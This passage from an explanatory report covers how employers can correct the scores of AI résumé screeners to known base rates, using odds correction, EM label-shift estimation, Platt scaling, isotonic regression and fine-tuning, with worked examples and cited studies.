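Examples might also teach a model the base rate itself. In Gupta and colleagues' study, showing models a series of actual coin flips worked better than stating the odds. Three flips already helped significantly, although even 100 didn't bring the models all the way to the coin's true rate. The models also gave recent flips extra weight. The study described this with a running count of heads and tails in which each new flip reduces the weight of every older one by a fixed share. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the best fit gave the latest flip about 53% of the total weight, compared with 12% for the base version. If a screener behaved like that, its prior would depend mostly on the last few decisions in the prompt. The pattern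 varied between models, though, and the fit used sequences in which the coin's bias changed halfway through.

A short list of decisions is a poor way to convey a low base rate. If 5% of applicants succeed, a random sample of 20 past applicants has a 36% chance of containing no successes, and such a sample would not show the model what a good applicant looks like. Choosing ten successes and ten failures solves that problem but suggests a base rate of 50%. It seems better to use balanced examples to teach the criteria, vary their order, and set the base rate separately.

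### Asking for a probability

If the model gives a probability for each candidate, the employer can set the pass rate separately by choosing a cutoff after seeing the scores. But the probability depends on how the employer asks for it, as the earlier comparisons of verdicts and scores showed.

How much the model has to judge at once can affect its scores. In a second RecruitBench task, GPT-5.2 scored how well a candidate fitted each of 18 jobs, and a job needed at least 7 out of 10 to count as a match. Sood first put all 18 jobs in one prompt, then split them into groups of six. Recall rose from 24% to 51% while precision stayed at about 28%, so roughly twice as many jobs reached the cutoff. Sood made the change to improve speed and accuracy, without telling the model to be more generous. An employer that scores applicants in batches is therefore likely to see a different pass rate if it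 changes the batch size.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. Their second estimates came close to what Bayes' rule gives when applied to their other answers. This shows that these models can combine their own priors with evidence, but the experiment didn't test whether they would adopt a prior supplied by an employer.

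Both models almost always said that nurses never perform surgery, which makes the correct second estimate 100%. Claude's second estimate was exactly 100% in all 210 sessions where it estimated those frequencies first, but its median was 95% when it estimated them last. GPT-4o showed a similar effect, and people showed a smaller one. A screening prompt can likewise ask for the evidence before or after the probability. Asking for the evidence first seems sensible, and the order has to be the same for every applicant for their scores to be comparable.

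Vitali and Banaji's title refers to another finding, that the models gave low ratings to a person who said a man was more likely than a woman to be a doctor after hearing that both had performed surgery. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had used similar reasoning themselves. But if nurses never perform surgery, according to the models' own answers, then both people must be doctors, and the person was wrong to think the man more likely to be one. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model would object to a base rate for applicants as a whole.

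Finally, a model's stated probability may not match its verdict, as with DeepSeek's scores and shortlisting decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to check this in medical diagnosis. The researchers ask GPT-5 and other models for the probability of a disease and, separately, for a diagnosis based on the same evidence. An employer can do the same with a few hundred old applications, asking for a probability in one run and a verdict in another. If many applicants the model passes have lower probabilities than those it rejects, replacing the verdict with a probability cutoff will change who gets through as well as how many.

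## Can scores be corrected without knowing how individual applicants turned out?

Many employers know roughly what share of their applicants succeed but have never matched those outcomes to a model's scores. That share is enough to correct scores that are too high or too low for everyone, but it can't improve the ranking of applicants. An employer that doesn't know the share usually can't work it out from the scores.

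### Taking the top of the list

An employer with 1,000 applicants and time for 50 interviews can sort the applicants by score and interview the top 50. Only the order of the scores affects who gets an interview, so the scores don't need correcting. Any *strictly increasing* correction, meaning one that keeps a higher score higher, would leave the same 50 people at the top.

This works only if the scores separate the people near the cutoff. The résumé scores at micro1 didn't, because too many applicants had a perfect score. MATS's "lean advance" label covered more than two thirds of pairs, so a mentor with time for 20 applicants would have needed another way to choose among those with that label. The employer also has to wait until most applications are in.

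Ranking fills the 50 places whether the pool contains 200 good applicants or ten. To decide how many people to interview, or to apply a fixed cutoff, the employer needs scores that match applicants' actual chances of success. Fifty applicants who each score 80% seem to include 40 good ones, but if the model is lenient and only 3% of all applicants succeed, the real number may be closer to four.

### Correcting to a known rate

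The model's odds for an applicant are its implicit prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence in the application. Dividing by the implicit prior odds leaves only the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the true prior odds gives the corrected figure:

corrected odds = model's odds × true prior odds / implicit prior odds

Suppose a model gives an applicant 80%, the model's scores average 60%, and the employer's records show that 3% of applicants succeed. If the average is a fair estimate of the model's implicit prior, the applicant's odds are 4 according to the model, the implicit prior odds are 1.5, and the true prior odds are 3/97, or 0.031. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.031 / 1.5 = 0.082, or a probability of about 7.6%.

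The same calculation divides every applicant's odds by 48.5:

| Model's score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 99% | 67% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 80% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 0.9% |

An employer that wants to interview everyone with at least a 10% chance would set its cutoff at about 84% on the model's original scale. Rounding matters most near the top of that scale, where the correction turns 98% into 50% and 99% into 67%. If the model tends to give round numbers, scores corrected by this much won't be very precise. The correction doesn't change scores of exactly 0% or 100%.

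The correction can also change who gets an interview when several jobs share interviewers. Suppose a second job has a base rate of 20% and the model's implicit prior is again 60%. An applicant for that job who scores 70% has a corrected probability of 28%, the same as an applicant for the first job who scores 95%. The employer should estimate the implicit prior separately for each job, because a model's scores can be more generous for some jobs than others, much as the share of applicants that MATS's model advanced varied between mentors. Within one job, the correction changes the order of applicants only if the employer uses different base rates for different groups, which raises legal questions when the groups are demographic.

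The same correction applies to other classifiers, not just language models. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the formula for any number of outcomes and describes it as already well known. With two outcomes, the formula adds the same constant to every applicant's log-odds. *AdaPCLA* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic health records, proves this in a few lines.

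Banks face the same problem when they estimate how likely borrowers are to default. They fit a model to past loans, then adjust it to match the default rate they expect among current borrowers, whose outcomes they don't know yet. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, points out that this has no unique solution, because many different adjustments produce the right average. The simplest is to multiply every score by the same number. In the example, multiplying by 3/60 would move the applicant at 80% to 4% instead of 7.6%, and even the strongest applicant couldn't exceed 5%. The odds correction is right if only the base rate has changed, but an employer can't tell from the average whether anything else has.

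### Finding the implicit prior

The average score can be a poor estimate of the implicit prior. In the first section's pool of 1,000, with 50 qualified applicants, an implicit prior of 40% produces scores that average 28%. An employer that put 28% into the formula would estimate that each applicant who passed had a 21% chance of being qualified, when the true figure is 13.6%. This gap between the average and the prior is small when a model can barely tell applicants apart and grows as the model gets better at doing so.

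The employer can detect this mistake by adding up the corrected probabilities. They total about 79 expected successes, but the employer knows there should be 50. It can then lower every applicant's log-odds by whatever single amount brings the total to 50. This gives the correct probabilities, 13.6% for applicants who passed and 0.7% for those who didn't, without requiring the employer to know the implicit prior.

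Analysts who predict whether individual Americans will vote use this procedure to match known totals, and call it the "logit shift". *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (Rosenman, 2021) shows that it closely approximates the exact calculation, which is usually too slow to carry out. The approximation is most accurate when there are many people and their true probabilities cluster around 50%. A 3% success rate is far from 50%, so the method is safer for thousands of applicants than for a few dozen.

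*Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions on GPT-2 XL. One version took the average score as the model's implicit prior, and the other adjusted the scores until they matched a known total. The two performed about equally well, and a few dozen unlabelled texts were often enough. But GPT-2 XL is a very old model, and in three of the four datasets the categories were about equally common. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a 3% pool, where the two versions can differ a lot.

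The result also depends on the rate the employer supplies. At low rates, halving the rate roughly halves every probability. If 1.5% of applicants succeed, the applicant scored at 80% has a 3.9% chance. The rate has to refer to the same outcome and stage of the hiring process as the score.

### Two ways the correction fails

The formula assumes label shift, which means that only the proportions of qualified and unqualified applicants may differ between the training pool and the employer's pool. This assumption is slightly odd for a language model, which never had a training pool of applicants with a known success rate. In effect, the employer assumes that the qualified and unqualified people in its own pool differ in the way the model's scores imply.

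Suppose a job advertisement spreads to a site where people apply to everything, and the base rate of qualified applicants falls from 5% to 3%. Many of the new applicants have no relevant experience, so the screener easily rejects them. It still passes 90% of qualified applicants, but it now passes only 10% of unqualified ones, down from 30%. The likelihood ratio of a pass has therefore risen from 3 to 9. If the employer corrects only for the lower base rate, it will estimate that an applicant who passes has an 8.5% chance of being qualified, when the true chance is nearly 22%. Polished letters have the opposite effect. They make unqualified applicants harder to recognise, so the employer would overestimate the chance.

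The formula also assumes that the scores would be calibrated in a pool where the implicit prior was the true rate. Scores from an overconfident model would not be. For example, a model with an implicit prior of 50% might treat a famous university and a famous first employer as two separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 7. If that employer recruits mainly from that university, the second adds almost no information. The model's odds are 49 to 1 when they should be about 7 to 1, so it gives 98% instead of 87.5%. Correcting to a 3% base rate makes the error larger, giving 60% instead of 18%.

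Knowing the exact base rate doesn't help if the scores contain no useful information about the outcome. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tested classifiers of mass-shooting risk on data from a source they hadn't been trained on. The classifiers identified none of the cases in the highest risk category, even after the researchers corrected the probabilities with the true frequency of every category in the new data, which nobody would know in practice.

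### Estimating an unknown rate

Saerens and colleagues are best known for a method that tries to estimate the new base rate from the scores themselves. It is a form of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a general technique that alternates between guessing something unknown and improving the guess. For a screener it works like this:

1. Start with the implicit prior as the guess for the base rate.
2. Correct every applicant's score to that rate, using the odds formula.
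3. Average the corrected scores, and make the average the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the pool of 1,000, the screener gives the 330 people it passes a 66.7% chance of being qualified and the 670 it rejects an 8.7% chance. The first guess at the share who are qualified is 40%, but the scores average 27.8%, so that becomes the second guess. Correcting the scores to match it gives 53.6% and 5.2%, which average 21.2%, the third guess. The next guess is 17.2%. After ten rounds it is 8.5%, and it eventually settles at 5%, the true rate. Saerens and colleagues had worried that the method could get stuck at an estimate that was only locally best, but Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) proved that it can't, in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. An employer still has to run enough rounds, because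 stopping early leaves the estimate too high.

When a screener has only two possible scores, a shortcut gives the same answer. Here, the screener would pass 30% of applicants if none were qualified and 90% if all were. The observed pass rate of 33% is one twentieth of the way from 30% to 90%, so the base rate is 5%. This is a simple case of the older *confusion matrix* method, which requires knowing how often the screener passes qualified and unqualified applicants.

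The shortcut's estimate is also fragile when successes are rare. If the screener actually passes 35% of unqualified applicants, not 30%, the estimate rises from 5% to 12.9%. Even if both pass rates are correct, chance variation among 1,000 applicants can easily move the estimate anywhere between about 0% and 10%. An overall pass rate below 30% would imply a negative base rate. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, found such impossible results to be common in practice and proposed a version of the method that searches only among possible rates.

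Saerens and colleagues tested their method by training a small neural network on artificial data in which two classes were equally common, then applying the network to data in which one class was rarer. When the rarer class's true share was 20%, the method's average estimate was 21.4%. When the true share was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, still too close to the 50% in the training data. Correcting the scores in the 10% case still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got by using the true share.

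They also tried three medical datasets in which 20% of cases belonged to the rarer class. On the diabetes and liver data, the correction raised accuracy from about 68% to about 76%. But always choosing the more common class would have been right 80% of the time, so the corrected networks still fell short of Meehl and Rosen's standard, even when the correction used the true rate. The networks' probabilities must therefore have been poorly calibrated, which is unsurprising because each network had learned from only 100 cases.

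Some later papers address this weakness. Alexandari and colleagues got the best results by first calibrating the scores on labelled cases and then running EM. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, note that later papers rarely mention the need for reasonably accurate probabilities. Their alternative starts from the cases a classifier is most confident about and updates the estimated rate one case at a time. It beat EM on two image datasets, but it relies on the classifier being confident and correct about most cases, and current evidence on résumé screening gives little reason to expect that. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, developed a version for cases that arrive one by one, which they also tested on images. It would suit an employer that accepts applications all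 year.

### Why one pool of applicants isn't enough

A more basic obstacle with language models is that EM requires the prior built into the scores, which was set at 40% in the example. For an ordinary classifier, that prior can be calculated from the success rate in its training set. Because a language model has no such training set, the usual substitute is its average score over some reference pool.

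If the employer uses its current applicants as the reference pool, EM returns the average it started with. Alexandari and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the reference pool and the new pool are alike. If the model's scores average 60% for this year's applicants, EM will therefore estimate 60%, even if the true rate is 3%. With last year's applicants as the reference pool, EM can indicate that the share of good applicants has risen or fallen since then, but not that the model's scores were too high in both years.

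The average score alone is ambiguous because a high average can mean a lenient model or a strong applicant pool. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in image classification, where the two explanations call for opposite corrections. Its method prepares a correction for each explanation, then uses the images to choose between them. An employer's best equivalent to the images is a count of how many past applicants succeeded. Most employers can get this count from their hiring funnel data without linking individual outcomes to scores.

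### Why a balanced result is the wrong target

Researchers who first noticed that language models favour certain answers mostly assumed that all answers should be equally common. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues introduced *contextual calibration*, in which the user replaces the text with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and records the probability the model gives each answer. The user then divides the probabilities for real texts by these figures and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gave "N/A" a 70% chance of being qualified, an applicant at 80% would drop to 63%. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes this method and compares it with later ones.

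Zhou and colleagues found that "N/A" isn't always neutral. When the task was to judge whether a sentence answered a question, and both were "N/A", the model tended to output "yes", presumably because the two matched. A blank application seems even less neutral, since a sensible model would give it a very low score. If the blank scored 5%, the method would raise the applicant's score from 80% to nearly 99%.

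*Batch calibration* avoids invented inputs. It averages the model's scores over a batch of real texts and treats that average as the bias to remove. Averaged over 13 language tasks, it did better than earlier methods. For a yes-or-no screener, however, it passes everyone who scores above the batch's average. If the average is 60%, an applicant who scored 60% is adjusted to 50%.

In a pool of 1,000 with 30 qualified applicants, this would typically pass around 500 people. Even if all 30 were among them, precision would be only 6%. Batch calibration removes the implicit prior but replaces it with a prior of 50%, which suits a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews. Estienne and colleagues showed that contextual calibration is a special case of the same correction, and their approach lets the user enter a known rate instead. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*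 (2023) also assumes that the answers are equally common, but acknowledges that this is untrue in many realistic cases.

### A test on five datasets

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026) is the most thorough recent test of these corrections. It studied models that return a probability for each option the user supplies, without writing any text, and focused on Jev, a commercial model released the month before. None of its five public datasets concerns hiring: two contain requests to digital assistants, and the other three cover financial news, hate speech and types of question.

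Iqbal and colleagues changed the base rates artificially by resampling test cases with known answers. Jev's implicit prior was its average prediction on a separate set of cases. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped predictions by the model's confidence in its top answer, then compared that confidence with the share of top answers that were correct in each group.

EM with the implicit prior reduced the error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, where Jev was worst calibrated. On the other three datasets, the effect was not statistically significant. Iqbal and colleagues reduced the error much more by calibrating Jev on labelled cases before running EM. On hate speech under shifted base rates, the error was 27.1% without correction, 25.4% with EM alone, and 7.1% with both steps.

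The likely reason is that EM corrected for the change in base rates but left Jev's original bias in place. Hate speech made up 31% of the cases, but Jev and two similar models gave it an average probability of 44% to 58%, depending on the model. When the base rates hadn't changed, EM barely altered Jev's error. Starting EM from the true frequencies of the original data made the results worse. On financial news, the error rose to 17.2%, compared with 10.7% for uncorrected scores and 8.9% when EM started from Jev's implicit prior. The formula has to remove the prior that is built into the scores, which is Jev's own.

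Contextual calibration did much worse. It raised Jev's error on financial news from 10.7% to 47.2%, and it made every model tested without task-specific training less accurate on both difficult datasets.

The modest gains from EM probably overstate how well it would work in hiring. Resampling guarantees that label shift holds, but in a real applicant pool the documents and the people change too. The error measure also looks only at the top answer. In a 3% pool the top answer is nearly always "no", so a useless screener that gave everyone a 3% chance would score almost perfectly on it. Averages over many simulated shifts can also hide bad individual cases, which matters because an employer with a fixed cutoff faces one pool at a time. Under a moderate shift, the error rate among Jev's most confident predictions hardly changed on average, but on hate speech a single shift raised it by as much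 as 22 points.

Iqbal and colleagues also measured how many labelled examples a trained model needed to classify more accurately than Jev, which had no examples from the task. One competitor was DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. The other was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that they adapted by training a small set of additional weights:

| Dataset | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels Qwen3.5-4B needed |
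|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial news | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Assistant requests, 64 types | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| Assistant requests, 150 types | not clearly ahead with all 14,939 | 500–2,500, and only just |

Trained models needed the fewest labels to overtake Jev on the tasks Jev did worst. Predicting who will succeed in a job may resemble those tasks, because it has few possible outcomes and existing models do it poorly. But if only 3% of applicants would succeed, a hundred labelled applicants would include only about three successes. The 100 to 250 hate speech labels included roughly 30 to 80 examples of hate speech. To get that many successes, an employer would need outcomes for about 1,000 to 2,600 applicants.

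## How should an employer use its own outcome data?

An employer that has matched past scores to what happened to each applicant can correct more than the average score. It can move the cutoff, shift every score, reshape the scores, or train a model that ranks applicants differently. The last two methods need more data because they fit more numbers to it. The number of applicants who succeeded matters more than the number who applied. All four methods assume that the recorded outcomes are reliable.

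### How little one vacancy reveals

Suppose 150 people apply for a job and five succeed. The observed rate is 3.3%, but with different luck there could easily have been three successes or eight. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for small samples of yes-or-no results. Here, that interval puts the underlying rate between about 1.4% and 7.6%.

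That range is wide enough to change decisions. In the earlier example of correcting to a known rate, a model with an implicit prior of 60% gave an applicant a score of 80%. This applicant's corrected chance is about 4% at a base rate of 1.4%, and about 18% at a base rate of 7.6%. If the employer interviews everyone above 10%, five successes are too few to decide whether to interview this applicant. Ten such vacancies, with 50 successes among 1,500 applicants, would narrow the base-rate range to between 2.5% and 4.4%.

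### Pooling similar jobs

Most employers don't have ten identical vacancies. Estimating each job's rate separately mostly measures luck, while using one rate for every job ignores real differences. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that pulls each job's estimate towards the average of similar jobs, and pulls harder when the job has little data of its own:

pooled rate = (job's successes + k × average rate) / (job's applicants + k)

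Here k is the number of applicants that the average counts for. It is large when similar jobs have similar rates and small when they differ a lot, and statistical software can estimate it from how much the jobs' rates vary beyond what chance would produce. In this example, the average is 5% and k is 200, which would suit a group of jobs whose true rates mostly lie between 2% and 8%:

| Successes and applicants | Job's own rate | Pooled rate |
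|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 4.5% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 6.4% |
| 5 of 150 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 60 of 2,000 | 3.0% | 3.2% |

Pooling narrows the plausible range for the job with five successes to about 2.4–6.6%. That range is reliable only if the job's success rate is similar to those of the other jobs. If its true rate is 15%, the pooled estimate will be too low until the job has built up a good deal of data.

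Pooling data on jobs from different employers may work poorly. At the three Mexican firms that Alidaee and colleagues studied, a model trained on one firm's workers ranked another firm's workers no better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.51. Pooling jobs within one employer is safer, provided they are at the same hiring stage and have a similar mix of referrals and open applications. Companies that predict clicks on advertisements have a related problem with rarely seen categories. *MLPlatt* (2026) describes one solution, ConfCalib, which accounts for how much data each category has when it corrects the predictions.

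### Four ways to correct the scores

Moving the cutoff fits a single number, so it can correct a pass rate that is too high or too low but leaves the probabilities as wrong as before. It can also overfit. An employer that wants to miss nobody who would succeed might set the cutoff just below the lowest score among its five past successes, which gives perfect recall on past applicants. Recall on new applicants will average only 83%, because a new success has a one-in-six chance of scoring below all five old ones. With 50 past successes, the average would be 98%.

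Shifting the *intercept* also fits one number, the constant that the earlier correction to a known rate added to every applicant's log-odds. It fixes scores that are too high or too low for everyone. Any chance error in the count of successes affects every applicant's probability.

Alidaee and colleagues shifted the intercepts of the three firms' models so that their average predictions were equal. Before the shift, the applicants with the best test scores seemed to gain 26.9 percentage points in predicted retention by applying to their best-matching firm. After the shift, the gain was 7 points smaller, because part of it had come from some firms keeping more of their workers regardless of whom they hired.

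*Platt scaling* fits a slope as well as an intercept:

corrected log-odds = intercept + slope × model's log-odds

In Platt scaling, a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, noted that models which wrongly treat pieces of evidence as independent push probabilities towards 0 and 1. In the earlier example of a famous university and a famous first employer, the model made this mistake, and correcting only for the base rate left its estimate far too high. Platt scaling with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −3.48 gives the right answer, 18%.

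A popular alternative, *temperature scaling*, fits only the slope. Without an intercept, it can't bring a score of 80% below 50%, so it is unsuitable when the screener is lenient and the base rate is low. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of Gemma3-1B, a small model, had a calibration error of 0.687 on one set of questions. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

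*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), a study of job recommendations, fitted the same kind of curve to real hiring data. From 79,097 applications, of which 3,469 led to a hire, it estimated the log-odds of being hired as −4.113 plus 0.061 times a machine-learning score. A score of 0 means a 1.6% chance of being hired, and a score of 20 means about 5%. With so many hires, the slope has a margin of error of only about 9%. An estimate from five successes would be nearly useless. If the model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, the margin would be roughly ±0.9, so a true slope of 0.5 could be estimated as negative, which would reverse the ranking. Fifty successes would reduce the margin to about ±0.3. An employer with many jobs but little data on each could fit one slope for all of them and a partially pooled intercept for each.

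*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. It sorts past applicants by score, and wherever a higher-scoring group succeeded less often than the group below it, it merges the two and gives both their average success rate. The estimated chance of success therefore rises in steps. Because the method doesn't assume a particular curve, it can repair distortions that Platt scaling can't, such as when the success rate barely changes for scores up to 90 and then rises sharply.

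The staircase overfits most at its ends. Anyone who scores below every past success gets exactly 0%, and if the top scorer happened to succeed, anyone who scores as high gets 100%. *Beyond ECE* (2026) checked for high confidence in wrong predictions on 15 datasets. It classed the probabilities as risky on 11 of them after isotonic regression, 6 with no correction, and 3 after Platt scaling.

Isotonic regression also creates ties between candidates. Across 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits*, it reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5 on average, and to one in the worst cases. Platt scaling kept them all. With five past successes, isotonic regression can't produce more than six levels, which is a problem for an employer trying to pick the best 20 people. A common rule of thumb is to avoid it with fewer than about 1,000 cases. A pool where 3% succeed probably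 needs many more, because 1,000 applicants would include only about 30 successes.

With very little data, leaving the scores alone may be best. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to a model's ratings of art criticism. With 50 labelled examples, the average error rose slightly, from 0.454 for the uncorrected ratings to 0.457 with the Platt-style curve and 0.461 with isotonic regression. With 295 examples, it fell slightly, to 0.446 and 0.449 respectively.

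### Training a model on outcomes

Unlike recalibration, *fine-tuning* can move a good applicant above a bad one whom the model originally scored higher, because it changes the model itself. It adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, so it can also learn coincidences in the data, such as a university or a phrase that a few past successes happened to share. Based on the label budgets that Iqbal and colleagues measured, an employer with a 3% success rate might need outcomes for 1,000 to 2,600 applicants before fine-tuning helps.

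More data would probably keep helping well beyond that point. Alidaee and colleagues had outcomes for between 1,682 and 3,314 workers per firm, and large shares of them had stayed. When they trained on only half of each firm's workers, the AUC at the three firms fell from 0.86 to 0.79, from 0.89 to 0.80, and from 0.91 to 0.85. When two models were trained on different halves of the same firm's workers, their rankings of new applications correlated at only 0.38 to 0.45. These were not language models, and they used answers to a test, which give a model far fewer accidental patterns to learn than free text does.

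Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared nine general language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data. On roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, Match Score had an AUC of 0.85, while the general models had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants follow normal curves with equal spread. The top 100 would then include about 26 qualified people with an AUC of 0.85 and 19 with an AUC of 0.77.

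Eightfold's *General-purpose LLMs fall short in fair, accurate hiring* uses the comparison to market Match Score, which Eightfold sells, and all four authors work for the company. To its credit, the test gave every model the same résumés with personal details removed, and Match Score's training data came from an earlier period than the test data. But the general models got no examples of past outcomes, so the study doesn't show whether an employer should buy a specialised model or fine-tune a general one. All the general models tested are also old by now.

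The outcome label was also broad, counting an on-site interview, an offer or a hire as a success. The reported precision figures suggest around half of the pairs were successes, far more than in an ordinary applicant pool. Anzenberg and colleagues set each model's cutoff at its own median score, so they didn't test whether any model passed the right share of people. As with MATS's labels, the scores may have influenced the outcomes if recruiters saw them.

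Most of the 2026 evidence on fine-tuned screeners doesn't measure real outcomes. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a small model trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mini. It matched 888 of 927 values recruiters had recorded (96%), but the recruiters had seen the system's prediction first and gave feedback only on selected candidates. Training on another model's labels would also copy that model's leniency. *Enhancing Online Recruitment with Category-Aware MoE and LLM-based Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a randomised test on a recruitment platform, which is a stronger design, but the test ran for only seven working days and measured what users did on the site, not job performance. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), Zhao and Wei review 40 works on recruitment AI and warn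 that better predictions on a company's private records don't prove better hiring.

### Estimating a rate from a labelled sample

Sometimes an employer needs only the share of a new pool that is qualified, for instance to correct this year's scores. It can have reviewers label a sample of applicants and use the screener's errors on that sample to correct its overall pass rate:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

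*Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of qualified applicants the screener passes, and *specificity* is the share of unqualified applicants it rejects. The first section's screener has a pass rate of 33%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so the estimated base rate is 0.03 / 0.6, or 5%. This is the same confusion matrix method, but the error rates come from labelled applicants.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those error rates. Suppose the employer estimated them from 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, then screened 1,000 new people. By the paper's formula, the true rate could be from 0% to about 18%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, since most applicants are unqualified. The paper's rule for dividing the labels would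 sample about 3.5 unqualified applicants for each qualified one, but that only lowers the upper limit to about 17%.

The employer would do better to label a random 200 of the new applicants and count how many are qualified. If ten are, the plausible range for the base rate is 2.7% to 9.0%. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a model's verdicts gives a more precise estimate than counting, assuming the model can judge any number of cases. A screener that is equally accurate on qualified and unqualified applicants has no advantage at any base rate unless it is right more than 85% of the time, and at a base rate of 5% it must be right about 96% of the time. The screener in the example has no advantage at any base rate. Lee and colleagues also tested seven models as judges of which chatbot answer people would prefer. None had an advantage, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

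The formula is more useful when the employer has old labels but none for the new pool. It stays valid when the base rate changes, as long as the screener still passes the same share of qualified applicants and the same share of unqualified ones. Those shares would change if applicants began sending more polished letters.

When the employer does have a random labelled sample from the current pool, it can combine the two sources through *prediction-powered inference*. This takes the model's average over everyone and adds the average difference between the human labels and the model's verdicts in the sample. If the screener passes 33% of all applicants, and reviewers find 5% of the sample qualified where the screener passed 33%, the estimate is 33 − 28 = 5%. The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that the combined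 data are worth:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all applicants))

At a base rate of 5%, the example screener's ρ² is only about 0.08, so combining its output with 200 labels among 1,000 applicants gives the precision of 213 labels alone. At a base rate of 40%, ρ² is about 0.35 and the equivalent is 277 labels. Arawjo considers a judge not worth using when its ρ² is below 0.2.

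Arawjo's other warning applies to any employer that uses average model scores to compare groups, such as applicants from two job boards. A model can agree with human reviewers on most applicants and still score one group's style slightly higher, and in a large sample that small bias looks like a real difference. In one simulation with yes-or-no scores, the model and the humans agreed closely (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), yet tests on the uncorrected scores showed a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, when the error rate should have been 5%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per group, and no fewer than 15. These can't be labels the employer used to adjust the prompt, so Purdue, for example, couldn't also have used its sample statements to measure its screener's errors.

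### When correcting for a trait backfires

An employer may want to correct a specific bias in a screener, such as a bias toward long, elaborate applications. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies the usual method, which adds length or elaboration to a statistical model of the judge's choices and then subtracts its effect.

They proved that the judge's choices alone can't reveal that effect. If the judge prefers longer answers, the longer answers may be better, or the judge may simply like length, and both explanations fit every comparison equally well. In their experiments, 26 times as many comparisons added no information. The method still produces an answer because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated, so it subtracts real quality when good answers tend to be longer.

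In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and the trait rose, and began to do harm at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. In real data, a correction fitted with human labels raised agreement with people from 58% to 86% on one part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks more impressive. But on SummEval, a collection of summaries where people rated longer ones higher, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. Correction substantially helped five cheaper judge models that favoured elaborate answers, but did little or nothing for most of the strongest judges, which barely had that bias.

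In hiring, a useful trait can become misleading. On Freelancer.com, a tailored application stopped predicting who would complete a job once language models became common. Removing a preference for tailored applications would probably have made a screener worse in 2021 and better in 2024.

Xu and colleagues propose using a correction only if it doesn't reduce agreement with a few trusted labels. With ten or more labelled comparisons, no harmful correction passed this test in their experiments, though the sample was small enough that the true failure rate could be as high as 6% of pools. The test was also conservative. When length was irrelevant to quality, the correction passed in 34% of cases with ten labels and 59% with 40.

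Their other solution is to show the judge the same content in a short and a long version. An employer can do this with old résumés to measure how much length alone changes the score. The employer needs outcome data to find out whether length also indicates anything about the applicant.

### Checking the screener on later applicants

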